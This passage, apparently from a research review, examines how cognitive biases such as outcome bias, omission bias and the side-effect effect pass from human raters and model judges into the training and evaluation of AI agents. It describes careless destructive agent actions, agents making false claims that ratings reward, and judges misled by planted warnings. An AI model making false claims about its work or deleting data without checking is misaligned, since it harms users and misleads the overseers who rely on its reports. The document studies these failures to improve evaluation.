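Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct the ratings during training. Their method uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model with a rationality parameter $\beta$, which represents how reliably people choose the option they really prefer:

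$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A - r_B)\big).$$

Developers normally use the same $\beta$ for every vote. Lowering it for all votes would only stretch the scale of the rewards, without changing which run scores higher. Horter and colleagues instead set it separately for each vote. A language model estimates the probability $D$ that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big).$$

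The threshold $\theta$ determines when a vote starts to lose influence, and $k$ determines how quickly. In the main experiment, $\theta$ was 0.4 and $k$ was 30, so a vote with $D = 0.3$ got a $\beta$ of 0.95 and one with $D = 0.5$ got 0.05.

The researchers tested the method on questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. Each had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and the simulated raters preferred the wrong answer three times out of four. A model trained on these votes in the usual way gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time. With the adjusted $\beta$, it did so 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. Its score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, did not change significantly.

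The method depends on how well the language model detects the bias. Compared with ordinary training, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the language model identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four types it identified less than 55% of the time. The votes were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language model can recognize bias in real people's choices.

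Agent runs would be a harder test, because many raters have good reasons to prefer a faster run, and a single vote for the careless run doesn't show whether luck influenced it. Suppose the language model assigns $D = 0.5$ to every vote for the careless run in the worked example and $D = 0.3$ to every vote for the careful one. The fitted gap then changes from +0.10 to about −3.6. The careful run is ahead again, but by seven times as much as it should be, and an agent trained on that reward could waste hours on unnecessary checks. Such overcorrection did no damage in Horter and colleagues' experiment, because every question had one right answer.

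Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response shows the unwanted behavior. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the behavior more common than it was in the original model, but they haven't tested it in training. Using this penalty on agents would require a reliable detector of carelessness, and it wouldn't reduce any carelessness the original model already had.

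Both corrections also require someone to decide which preferences count as mistakes. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's choices risks paternalism, but they defend it where long-running psychological research shows that people choose less rationally. That defense is strongest for the outcome effect when raters knew the odds, and weaker for omissions, because many people think causing harm really is worse than allowing it.

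## Comparisons of language models before and after fine-tuning

Outside researchers usually can't see the votes that shaped a commercial model, but some developers publish both a base model and a fine-tuned version, which researchers can compare. The base model has learned only to continue text, while the fine-tuned version has also learned from example answers and, in many cases, human preferences. If a bias is weak in the base model and strong in the fine-tuned version, then fine-tuning either created the bias or brought out one that the base model had already learned. Skewed human ratings are one possible source, because a reward model learns to predict raters' votes, including any bias in them. Two studies from 2025 made this comparison, one for omission bias and one for the side-effect effect.

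### A stronger preference for doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with four fine-tuned models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the first study gave 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, to the models and 285 Americans. They also received nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

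In the moral dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. In the group problems, they also gave more altruistic answers than people did. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. By these figures, the models were more altruistic than people only when the altruistic option required no action.

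The second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas to test whether answers stayed consistent. Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on a call for an important meeting. Someone who answers "no" to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" should answer "yes" to "Do you stay in the meeting?" Most of the models favored inaction and also leaned toward "no" however the question was worded. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. In that study, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models.

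The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version showed strong biases toward inaction and toward "no", but the base model did not. Neither did Centaur, a version researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), an earlier version of the article, concludes in its abstract that the biases "likely arise from fine-tuning models for chatbot applications". Centaur's results narrow this conclusion by showing that fine-tuning on human data doesn't always produce the biases.

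These studies asked what someone should do, whereas people who read the tennis story judged what John West had done. A model could recommend inaction without judging harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. Still, an agent should learn to prefer inaction from raters who excuse omissions, so the result fits that prediction. A developer who trained the chatbot to be cautious could also have produced this result.

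### Side effects before and after fine-tuning

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested judgments of intention directly, using 80 stories, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally.

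The researchers collected 283 answers per story from each model, to match the number of people in an earlier study. They varied how much randomness went into each answer and measured the side-effect effect as

$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{help}},$$

the average rating of intention for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones. The human figures in the table come from an earlier experiment in which 22 people judged 20 of the stories.

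| Model | Gap in base model | Harm, after fine-tuning | Help, after fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| People | | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

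(The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets.)

The gap was larger after fine-tuning in all six pairs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is less clear whether the models exaggerate the human effect, because the Llama and Mistral models showed about half the human gap, only the two larger Gemma models clearly exceeded it, and the human sample was small.

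Fine-tuning could raise ratings for helpful side effects as well as harmful ones. The 7B Mistral model's average rating for helpful side effects rose from 3.55 to 6.39, well above the human figure. Most people deny that the chairman helped the environment intentionally, but this model tended to rate both kinds of side effect as intentional, and harmful ones more so. Only the largest Gemma model distinguished between help and harm as sharply as people do in the chairman experiments.

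### Replacing one layer's activations

Raimondi and colleagues also looked for where in the models the effect arises. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next. The team ran the same story through the base model and the fine-tuned model, then replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the base model's. The fine-tuned model's remaining layers computed a rating from the replaced activations. The researchers repeated this for every layer.

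At the most effective layer, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in the 8B Llama model, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in the 9B Gemma model. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the bias is located in a few middle-to-late layers and that developers could remove it without retraining. Average accuracy on four general tests fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

However, in the algorithm they describe, the swap discards everything the fine-tuned model's earlier layers have computed. The resulting hybrid has the base model's layers up to the swap and the fine-tuned model's layers after it. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all three hybrids scored closer to the base model than to the fine-tuned one. Mistral's accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell from 56% to 46%, a drop the average doesn't reflect. The swap may therefore have undone much of the fine-tuning, not only the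 part that produced this bias. The method shows where a change in the model matters, but not which training data caused it.

### Other explanations for the change

Developers fine-tune a model by giving it example answers, teaching it to follow instructions, adding safety rules and training it on preferences, and any of these could increase the gap. For example, a model that has learned from safety examples to condemn harm might give Bill a 10 even if no rater showed a side-effect effect. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate training on example answers from training on human feedback. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers behind the Llama comparison, told Dolan that training on what the company and its users considered good behavior had induced the biases. But the Llama comparison didn't isolate the users' preferences from the company's other choices.

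People barely have the bias toward "no", so the chat version of Llama can't have learned it by copying a similar bias in its raters. Perhaps raters preferred cautious answers, or the developer's examples contained many refusals. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar tendency in questions where moral caution seems irrelevant, such as whether a sentence was a definition. When Braun replaced a neutral choice between two English labels with a yes-or-no question, five models gave the answer equivalent to "no" between 31% and 203% more often. There was no consistent pattern in German or Polish. If fine-tuning can produce one bias that raters don't share, finding omission bias in the same model is weak evidence that raters passed it on.

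Base models may also be bad at the test. They have learned to continue documents, not to answer survey questions, so some of their ratings may have nothing to do with the story. If that is true of a share $g$ of the answers, the measured gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (1-g)\,\Delta.$$

If the 8B base version of Llama already had the fine-tuned version's gap of 1.60, but 85% of its ratings were unrelated to the story, its measured gap would be 0.24, which is what Raimondi and colleagues found. A control could rule this out by comparing ratings of someone who harmed others on purpose with ratings of someone who did so by accident. If a base model rated the first person much higher, a small side-effect gap would be more convincing. The 80 stories contained no such comparison.

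The wording of a test can also affect its results. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgments. Raimondi and colleagues used the same format for every model, which makes the models easier to compare, but that format may suit fine-tuned models better than base ones.

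The strongest evidence that fine-tuning brings out existing biases comes from Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo and T5, each on both models' sets of example answers, then measured 32 cognitive biases, including framing and loss aversion. Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models trained on the same examples, the opposite of what we would expect if the examples had created the biases. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping the models by base model scored 0.104, and grouping them by examples scored 0.028.

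Both scores are low, so the base model explains only part of the pattern. Fine-tuning can still have a large effect. In the original models, it raised one measure of how much believable conclusions distort logical judgments from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5, but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo. A base model can show almost no bias and still influence which bias appears after fine-tuning. Raimondi and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning amplifies asymmetries that the base model absorbed from human writing but didn't express consistently.

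Itzhak and colleagues also repeated each training run on the same data with different random settings, and some biases changed a good deal. Cheung and colleagues compared one Llama base model with one chat version, so their results can't show how much another run would have differed. But the experiment with OLMo and T5 swapped example answers, not preference votes, so it can't show whether biased votes would have had a larger effect.

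### An experiment that could find the source

To find out whether raters' votes cause these biases, researchers would have to change the votes and keep everything else the same. They could train one base model on one set of example answers and make identical copies. People would compare pairs of agent runs, including matched runs to measure how strongly these raters excuse omissions. The researchers would then build several training sets from the votes. One would keep the votes unchanged, one would reverse just enough of them to remove the bias, and one would reverse enough to double it. Another would have the same number of reversals at random, to control for the noise that changing votes adds.

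After training, the researchers would measure each copy's bias $B$ and compare it with the bias $\delta$ in its votes:

$$B = \alpha + \beta\delta.$$

If $\beta$ is clearly above zero, training on the votes passes their bias to the model. $\alpha$ is the bias that remains when the votes have none, so it must come from the base model, the example answers or some other part of training. Each version would need several training runs to average out random variation. Repeating the experiment with a second base model would show whether $\beta$ depends on what the model learned from text. The same design would work for biases about side effects and luck.

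A cheaper first step would be to test an open model after each stage of training, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to do with Tülu 3 for a different bias. If the side-effect effect appeared only after preference training, the example answers used in earlier training would be a less likely source. But GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tülu 3, so the result wouldn't show that human raters had caused the effect.

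### Tests on newer models

No study seems to have compared these biases before and after fine-tuning in a model released in 2026, but researchers have tested newer fine-tuned models without that comparison. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend can put it out of its misery. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the model answers "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the second, the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects, and the model answers "Will you stop your friend?" Two "no" answers mean that the driver does nothing in either version, although the deer suffers in the first and dies quickly in the second. The paper counts this as omission bias, and two "yes" answers as a bias toward action.

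| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Of all 13 models, ten gave two "no" answers more often than two "yes" answers. The other three, GPT-4o, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave two "yes" answers more often. Larger models were less prone to inaction in the three families where Lee and colleagues compared sizes, the opposite of the trend for side effects in Gemma. The percentages probably overstate how often the bias occurs in ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers kept only dilemmas on which a simulated panel of philosophers disagreed. The five models in the table gave two "no" answers at an average rate of 16.6% on the selected dilemmas and 5.7% on a random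 sample of the excluded ones.

The test also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", since answering "no" always means doing nothing. Adding a question such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means doing nothing, would help separate them.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows that the direction of such response biases now varies between models. Huang ran 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, varying the wording, the order of the options and their labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values indicate a bias toward "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91. The word itself accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21. Reversing the question had little effect on GPT-5.6-Luna, but with neutral labels this model tended to affirm whatever the question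 proposed (+0.42). Fine-tuning therefore does not always produce a bias toward "no".

The closest evidence on outcome effects is Nakayashiki's experiment on lessons that models write for themselves. A chance failure clearly shifted the later choices of six models, by amounts ranging from about 11 percentage points for Grok 4.7 to 35 for Qwen 3.8 Max. The five less affected models were all Claude or GPT models. Fine-tuning might explain these differences, but the study included no base models for comparison, and it measured tool choices instead of blame.

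### Language models as raters

These results matter for evaluation because developers increasingly use fine-tuned models to judge other agents. A judge with the side-effect effect could repeat human raters' mistake in every run it scores. As with human raters who share a bias, adding more copies of the same judge wouldn't correct the bias. If developers train agents on the judge's ratings, the bias could spread to new models without further human input.

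A fine-tuned model need not reproduce human ratings of praise, so developers can't assume that it judges as people do. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 assigned the chairman "a lot of blame" in every run of the harm scenario and "a lot of praise" in 99.2% of runs of the help scenario, whereas people gave far more blame than praise. Both of the model's answers were at the top of the scale, so they can't show whether it would have given more blame than praise on a longer one.

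Existing tests of model judges mostly cover other biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) examines 12, including preferences for longer answers and for appeals to authority, and finds several in strong judges and reward models. None of the 12 is an outcome effect, a side-effect effect or omission bias. The catalogue used in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) includes a closer match, in which judges overlook faulty reasoning and consider only whether the final result is correct. Such a judge would probably pass an agent that deleted a folder without checking if a backup existed.

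Giving a judge more evidence may not be enough to prevent bias. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tests judges that can inspect the system an agent worked on. In one example, an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. One judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the run 0.99. Another judge confirmed the same thing, but had also received a false warning from a supposed expert, and it scored the run 0.70 and failed it. This is confirmation bias, not an outcome effect, but it shows that a judge can verify the facts and still give weight to information that should no longer matter.

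The usual way of validating judges could even favor biased ones. Suppose people take off $\delta_{\text{people}}$ points when a run ends badly through luck, and a model judge takes off $\delta_{\text{judge}}$. If they otherwise agree, their squared disagreement on an unlucky run is

$$(\delta_{\text{judge}} - \delta_{\text{people}})^2.$$

The disagreement between a judge and human raters is smallest when the judge has the same bias as they do. If people take off 10 points for bad luck, an unbiased judge disagrees with them by 10 points on every unlucky run, and a developer who selects judges by their agreement with human labels would reject it. Matched runs avoid this problem because the developer can compare the judge's two scores with each other instead of with human ratings.

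Changing the prompt has mixed effects. When Lee and colleagues asked eight models to reason step by step before answering, the average rate of two "no" answers fell from 30% to 14%, but the rate of two "yes" answers rose from 6% to 14%. Asking for a tentative answer and then the best case against it raised the rate of two "no" answers to 40%, and asking models to imagine the dilemma with the default reversed raised it to 57%. The researchers suspect that models that commit to inaction early go on to justify it.

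Huang let models answer in their own words instead of choosing from fixed options, and used a second model to classify their decisions. Two families of classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the responses and never assigned opposite decisions. A developer could use this method to keep a preference for the word "pass" or "fail" from affecting a judge's verdict. It wouldn't remove a bias in the judgment itself, because a judge that rates a harmful side effect as more intentional than a helpful one could do so just as clearly in free text.

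## Tests of rating procedures

Changing a model judge's prompt had mixed effects on its bias, but developers can also change how human raters work, for example by telling them the odds first or having them score a decision before they see how it turned out. Telling raters to ignore the outcome is probably not enough, since Baron and Hershey's participants let outcomes affect their ratings even when they thought they shouldn't. Psychologists have tested several other procedures, mostly on people judging other people.

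### Stating the risk or describing another ending

Kneer and Skoczeń tested three remedies with the story of Ms. Russel, the strawberry farmer whose workers' houses either flood or stay dry. In the first experiment, 175 people estimated the risk of a flood before learning what happened. They then read one of the two endings, estimated the risk again and rated how blameworthy Ms. Russel was. The first estimate was meant to keep the second one steady, but it did so only slightly. The two groups' first estimates didn't differ significantly, but their second estimates did. The effect of the ending on blame was d = 0.56, compared with 0.70 among people who hadn't estimated the risk beforehand.

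A reduction of 0.14 could easily be chance. The standard errors of the two effects are about 0.16 and 0.15, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.16^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.22,$$

and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about −0.29 to 0.57. Kneer and Skoczeń's own test also found no significant interaction, which means no reliable sign that the early estimate had changed the effect of the ending.

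In the next experiment, with 321 people, some participants read both possible endings and then learned which one had happened, while others read only one ending, as usual. Reading both endings reduced the effect on blame from 0.94 to 0.48 and the effect on punishment from 1.22 to 0.44. The usual procedure had produced an effect on blame of 0.70 in the earlier experiment, so these estimates vary a good deal even when the procedure is the same.

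For the third remedy, the story continued in court, where an expert witness said there had been a 5% chance of a flood that year. Among the 169 people who read this version, the ending no longer had a significant effect on perceived risk or negligence. It still affected blame (d = 0.38) and punishment (d = 0.63). More than half of the participants put the probability of a flood above 5%, so the remedy might work better if the expert's figure were harder to overlook.

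Kneer and Skoczeń repeated all of this with a second story. John is testing a newly repaired car and speeds through an intersection on a highway that is usually deserted. Either no other car is there, or he hits one and injures the driver. The table shows the effect of the ending on blame with and without each remedy. The last column gives the results of testing whether the remedy reduced that effect in the combined data from both stories.

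| Remedy | Flood story, without and with | Intersection story, without and with | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the risk before the ending | 0.70, 0.56 | 0.52, 0.68 | p = 0.337 |
| Describe the other possible ending | 0.94, 0.48 | 0.52, no significant effect | p = 0.009 |
| Have an expert state the risk | 0.70, 0.38 | 0.52, 0.40 | p = 0.027 |

In the second story, the effect on blame was larger when people estimated the risk first, though this may also be chance. The other two remedies reduced the effect. The expert's figure worked best on perceived risk in the flood story, and Kneer and Skoczeń consider it the most effective remedy. For blame, their results don't show that it works better than describing the other ending, and they didn't test the two against each other.

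The remedies also provide evidence about whether the outcome effect is an error. An expert's figure gives people new information about the risk, so it can remove reasonable inferences as well as unreasonable ones. Describing the other ending adds almost no information, because readers already know that the river might have stayed low. If the effect came only from sound reasoning about the evidence, as Hedden's defense implies, this reminder should have changed little. But participants may also have taken the second ending as a hint that the researchers wanted them to disregard what happened.

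Training raters to recognize the bias looks less promising. Kneer and Skoczeń cite an experiment in which explaining hindsight bias to people did not reduce it. They also cite an experiment on neuropsychological diagnosis in which asking people to give reasons for their judgments reduced the bias.

The documentation gives the odds for the deleted folder, but in most tasks somebody would have to estimate them. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts should carefully choose the experts who make such estimates because their figures have so much influence, and a developer has the same problem. If the form states a risk of 10% when the real risk is 1%, it misleads every rater in the same direction.

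### Comparing two runs side by side

Seeing both farmers together reduced the effect of luck on blame, but pairwise votes may not always protect against outcome bias. *Overcoming the outcome bias* (Sezer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tested comparisons between people who differed in their intentions as well as their results. One person had fair intentions but caused a bad result, and the other had selfish intentions but caused a good one. Participants judged either one of them or both together. They gave outcomes more weight when they saw both people, although the researchers had expected direct comparison to draw attention to intentions.

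The same thing happened when participants rewarded or punished the two people, judged the value of dealing with them again, and recommended how to divide money between investment managers. In the last experiment, drawing attention to intentions before revealing the outcomes helped participants who were comparing two people. Sezer and colleagues conclude that comparison had made it harder to attend to intentions. Perhaps a good and a bad result are easier to compare than two sets of motives.

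Other researchers have accused one of the paper's authors, the behavioral scientist Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in several other papers. Gino denies the accusations. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors disclose who collected the data for their joint work, the other three authors state that Gino did not help collect data for any of the five experiments. According to Zhang, only Sezer and Zhang had access to the data files.

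The two sets of results are compatible. Kneer and Skoczeń's participants could see that the farmers had done the same thing, so giving them different ratings would have looked inconsistent. Raters rarely get that cue in ordinary preference data, because the two runs they compare differ in much more than luck. A rater who prefers the run that ended well can usually find another reason to prefer it.

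Suppose raters compare a careful run, which checks for a backup, with a careless one, which doesn't. The list of backups is wrong for 1% of folders, so careful runs lose files 1% of the time, while careless runs lose them 10% of the time. If the losses are independent, neither run loses files in 89.1% of pairs, only the careless run does in 9.9%, only the careful run does in 0.9%, and both do in 0.1%.

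| What the rater sees | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Neither run loses files | 89.1% |
| Only the careless run loses files | 9.9% |
| Only the careful run loses files | 0.9% |
| Both runs lose files | 0.1% |

Only the third row matches the experiments by Sezer and colleagues, which compared a good decision that ended badly with a bad one that ended well. When exactly one run loses files, it is the careless run 92% of the time, so a rater who judges by the outcome usually picks the better run. The bigger problem is the first row, where both runs succeed and the careless one is faster. Comparing the runs can't correct for luck in those pairs, because the rater sees no difference in outcome and may never think about the loss that could have happened.

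A developer could add pairs of runs that differ only in whether the ending was lucky or unlucky, and ask raters which agent made the better decision. The correct answer would be a tie, so any consistent preference for the lucky run would measure the bias. Such pairs might also remind raters to ignore luck in their other ratings, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Hiding the outcome

The study closest to editing real agent runs comes from medicine. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 real cases in which a patient had been injured under anesthesia. For each case, they wrote a second version that changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent or from permanent to temporary. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, whether the care had been appropriate.

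Changing the injury in a case from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. The link between the injury's permanence and the ratings was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs of cases. The cases covered eight recognized classes of complication, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual case.

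These reviewers used their own sense of reasonable practice instead of a written standard, which may have made the injury more likely to influence them. Some of the shift may also have been reasonable, because a permanent injury can be a sign of a mistake that the case summary doesn't mention. Caplan and colleagues also compared one injury with another, so they can't show how reviewers would have rated the same care if the patient had been unharmed.

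PSNet, a patient-safety website run by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, recommends hiding outcomes from people who classify diagnostic mistakes and having an independent panel review the process of care in a structured way. These recommendations are not experimental results, but the case for hiding outcomes rests partly on logic. If raters don't know how a run ended when they score it, and can't change their scores later, the ending can't affect those scores.

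In Kneer and Skoczeń's first remedy, by contrast, people estimated the risk before learning the outcome but rated blame only afterward. To remove the effect, a developer has to collect the decision score itself before revealing the outcome.

Raters may still guess the outcome. An agent's final message might apologize, or the log might continue with twenty attempts to recover the files. If raters take off $\delta$ points for a bad ending and a share $\ell$ of them work out what happened, the average remaining effect is

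$$\ell\,\delta.$$

If the effect is 10 points and 30% of raters guess correctly, 3 points of the effect remain. A developer can reduce the share who guess correctly, $\ell$, by ending the recording at the deletion, but this also hides how the agent behaved afterwards. Whether the agent reports a loss honestly matters, so raters would have to score that separately.

Another drawback of hiding outcomes is that ratings collected too early can reward false claims, as Liang and colleagues found. Raters who can read the log are less likely to be misled, but if the log is incomplete, they may miss a false claim that the outcome would expose. One compromise is to let raters change the decision score after seeing the outcome only if they can point to a step they misread or a claim that turned out to be false. This rule is untested, and raters could use it to justify a change they wanted to make anyway.

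### Expert raters

Caplan and colleagues' reviewers were experts in the work they judged, so expertise alone doesn't remove the influence of outcomes. Legal experience doesn't remove the side-effect effect either. In *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) gave both versions of the chairman story to 36 professional French judges with an average of almost 17 years of experience. 86% of the judges said that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, and 11% said that he intentionally helped it. Although they saw both versions, 78% answered the two questions differently.

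In a second experiment, 32 other judges read about a mayor who builds a highway without caring about the environment. The construction either disturbs some animals temporarily or kills them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges' agreement that the mayor intentionally harmed the environment averaged 3.33 for the temporary disturbance and 5.18 for the deaths (d = 1.06). The judges apparently treated a worse side effect as more intentional, although the mayor's attitude was the same in both cases.

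Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020), in *Not as Bad as Painted?*, suspected that some readers didn't consider a temporary disturbance harmful at all. They repeated the experiment in Germany with 80 law students and 80 people without legal training. The effect was smaller among the law students (d = 0.40) than among the others (d = 0.98). The researchers then wrote four new stories in which both side effects were clearly harmful. In one, hospital patients lose either a tenth of their hearing or all of it. Neither the 194 law students nor the 200 other participants rated the worse harm as significantly more intentional.

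This result makes it less likely that severity alone affects judgments of intention, but the test may have been too weak, because the law students rated the harm similarly in the milder versions (an average of 5.44 out of 7) and the more severe ones (5.75). The new stories also compared harms only with other harms, so the result isn't evidence against the large gap between harm and help. Prochownik and colleagues add that under German criminal law, foreseeing a harm can be enough for some forms of intent. A lawyer who calls a foreseen harm intentional may therefore be applying a legal rule correctly.

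In five experiments with 1,446 people, reported in *Are Bad People More Culpable?*, Strohmaier and Kneer found that participants judged morally bad directors to have caused a harmful side effect more intentionally than morally good ones, and blamed them more. Legal professionals showed the same pattern as other participants. The severity of the outcome had limited and inconsistent effects. If raters similarly see AI companies as morally good or bad, hiding the agent's name, as CoArena does, could prevent some bias with almost no effort.

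Developers still need experts for their technical knowledge. Someone who manages storage systems knows that looking for a backup takes one command, and a casual user may not. But no study seems to have tested whether luck, side effects or omissions affect experts less than other raters when they rate AI agents.

### Checking every step

Another approach is to tell raters to review each step instead of forming an overall impression. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this with language models as judges, not people. The models judged runs from a simulated customer-support desk, where the agent had to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check eligibility before paying anything. A script produced 100 correct runs. Mohammadi then created 300 faulty runs, each by making one change to a correct run, such as leaving out the eligibility check.

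Because every faulty run has a clean original, the study can measure what it calls paired discrimination. For $N$ pairs,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i^{\text{faulty}} - y_i^{\text{clean}}\right),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the judge flags the run and 0 if it doesn't. A judge that flags every faulty run and no clean one scores 1. A judge that flags everything scores 0, even though it never misses a fault.

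Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge model that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the clean originals just as often, so its paired discrimination was zero. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones.

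The 50 runs with a missing eligibility check come close to testing the outcome effect. The agent happened to refund the right amount in 25 of them and paid too much in the other 25. The step-checking judge flagged all 50, so it didn't overlook the missing check when the refund was correct. But a yes-or-no flag can't show whether the judge would have scored the overpayments lower, and the two groups of runs came from different kinds of refund.

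Most of the benefit for these runs seems to come from seeing the steps. In a later experiment, Mohammadi showed the judge every step but told it to judge only the reply. The judge still flagged every refund made without the check, but missed 44 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the wrong information. Instructions therefore mattered more for subtle faults than for a skipped safety check.

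The step-checking judge rarely compared the reply with the evidence. When Mohammadi added one of four false promises to some replies, the judge always flagged one particular promise but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. A smaller model, given the same instructions, flagged all 100 clean runs. The better judge flagged none of the clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, almost half of its flags could be false.

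Faults that occur naturally may be harder to find than inserted ones. Mohammadi also had a language model act as the support agent in 60 runs. Automatic checks found problems in 13 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these, although it had flagged 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi had inserted. Both judges were small models released in 2024, so newer ones may do better. People may also do better, or they may do worse because they can grow tired or lose track over dozens of steps.

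### Runs that pass by luck

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often coding agents succeed despite a poor process. They collected attempts by eight models to fix real software problems, where automatic tests decide whether a fix works. They classified 10.7% of the 1,136 successful runs they analyzed as "lucky passes", in which the agent might have repeated failed edits without learning anything, undone its own progress or never checked its work. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. Ranking the models by process quality instead of pass rate moved some by as many as five places.

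AgentLens scores runs with fixed rules instead of human or AI judges. It labels each step as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. It combines several successful runs on the same task into a map of known solutions, leaving out the run it is scoring. A run earns more points if it covers more of a known solution and moves sensibly from exploring to editing to checking. Passing the tests adds 10 points out of 100, which doesn't change the order among successful runs because they all get the same bonus. A successful run that scores below 47 counts as lucky.

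A low score doesn't prove that an agent was lucky, because a sound but unusual solution could lose points for not resembling any other successful run. Sahoo and colleagues based the cutoff on a threshold that separated passing runs from failing ones, not on people's judgments of quality. Seven annotators checked a sample of the step labels and agreed closely, but they judged the type of each step, not the quality of the run. Retrying until a test passes is often harmless in software, where a failed attempt usually only wastes time, but an agent that deletes a folder without checking it can't try again.

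The finding still matters for training because, as Sahoo and colleagues point out, several training datasets select runs by whether they passed. A developer who did this with the study's sample would include all 122 lucky passes as examples to imitate. Human ratings wouldn't necessarily remove them, since raters who focus on the result would approve the same runs.

### Side effects and omissions

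Researchers have tested far fewer remedies for the other two biases. The French judges showed that seeing both versions of the chairman story doesn't remove the side-effect effect. Explaining the terms may not help much either. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde report that most studies find jurors have trouble distinguishing legal categories of mental state, such as intention and knowledge, and that instructions usually make little difference.

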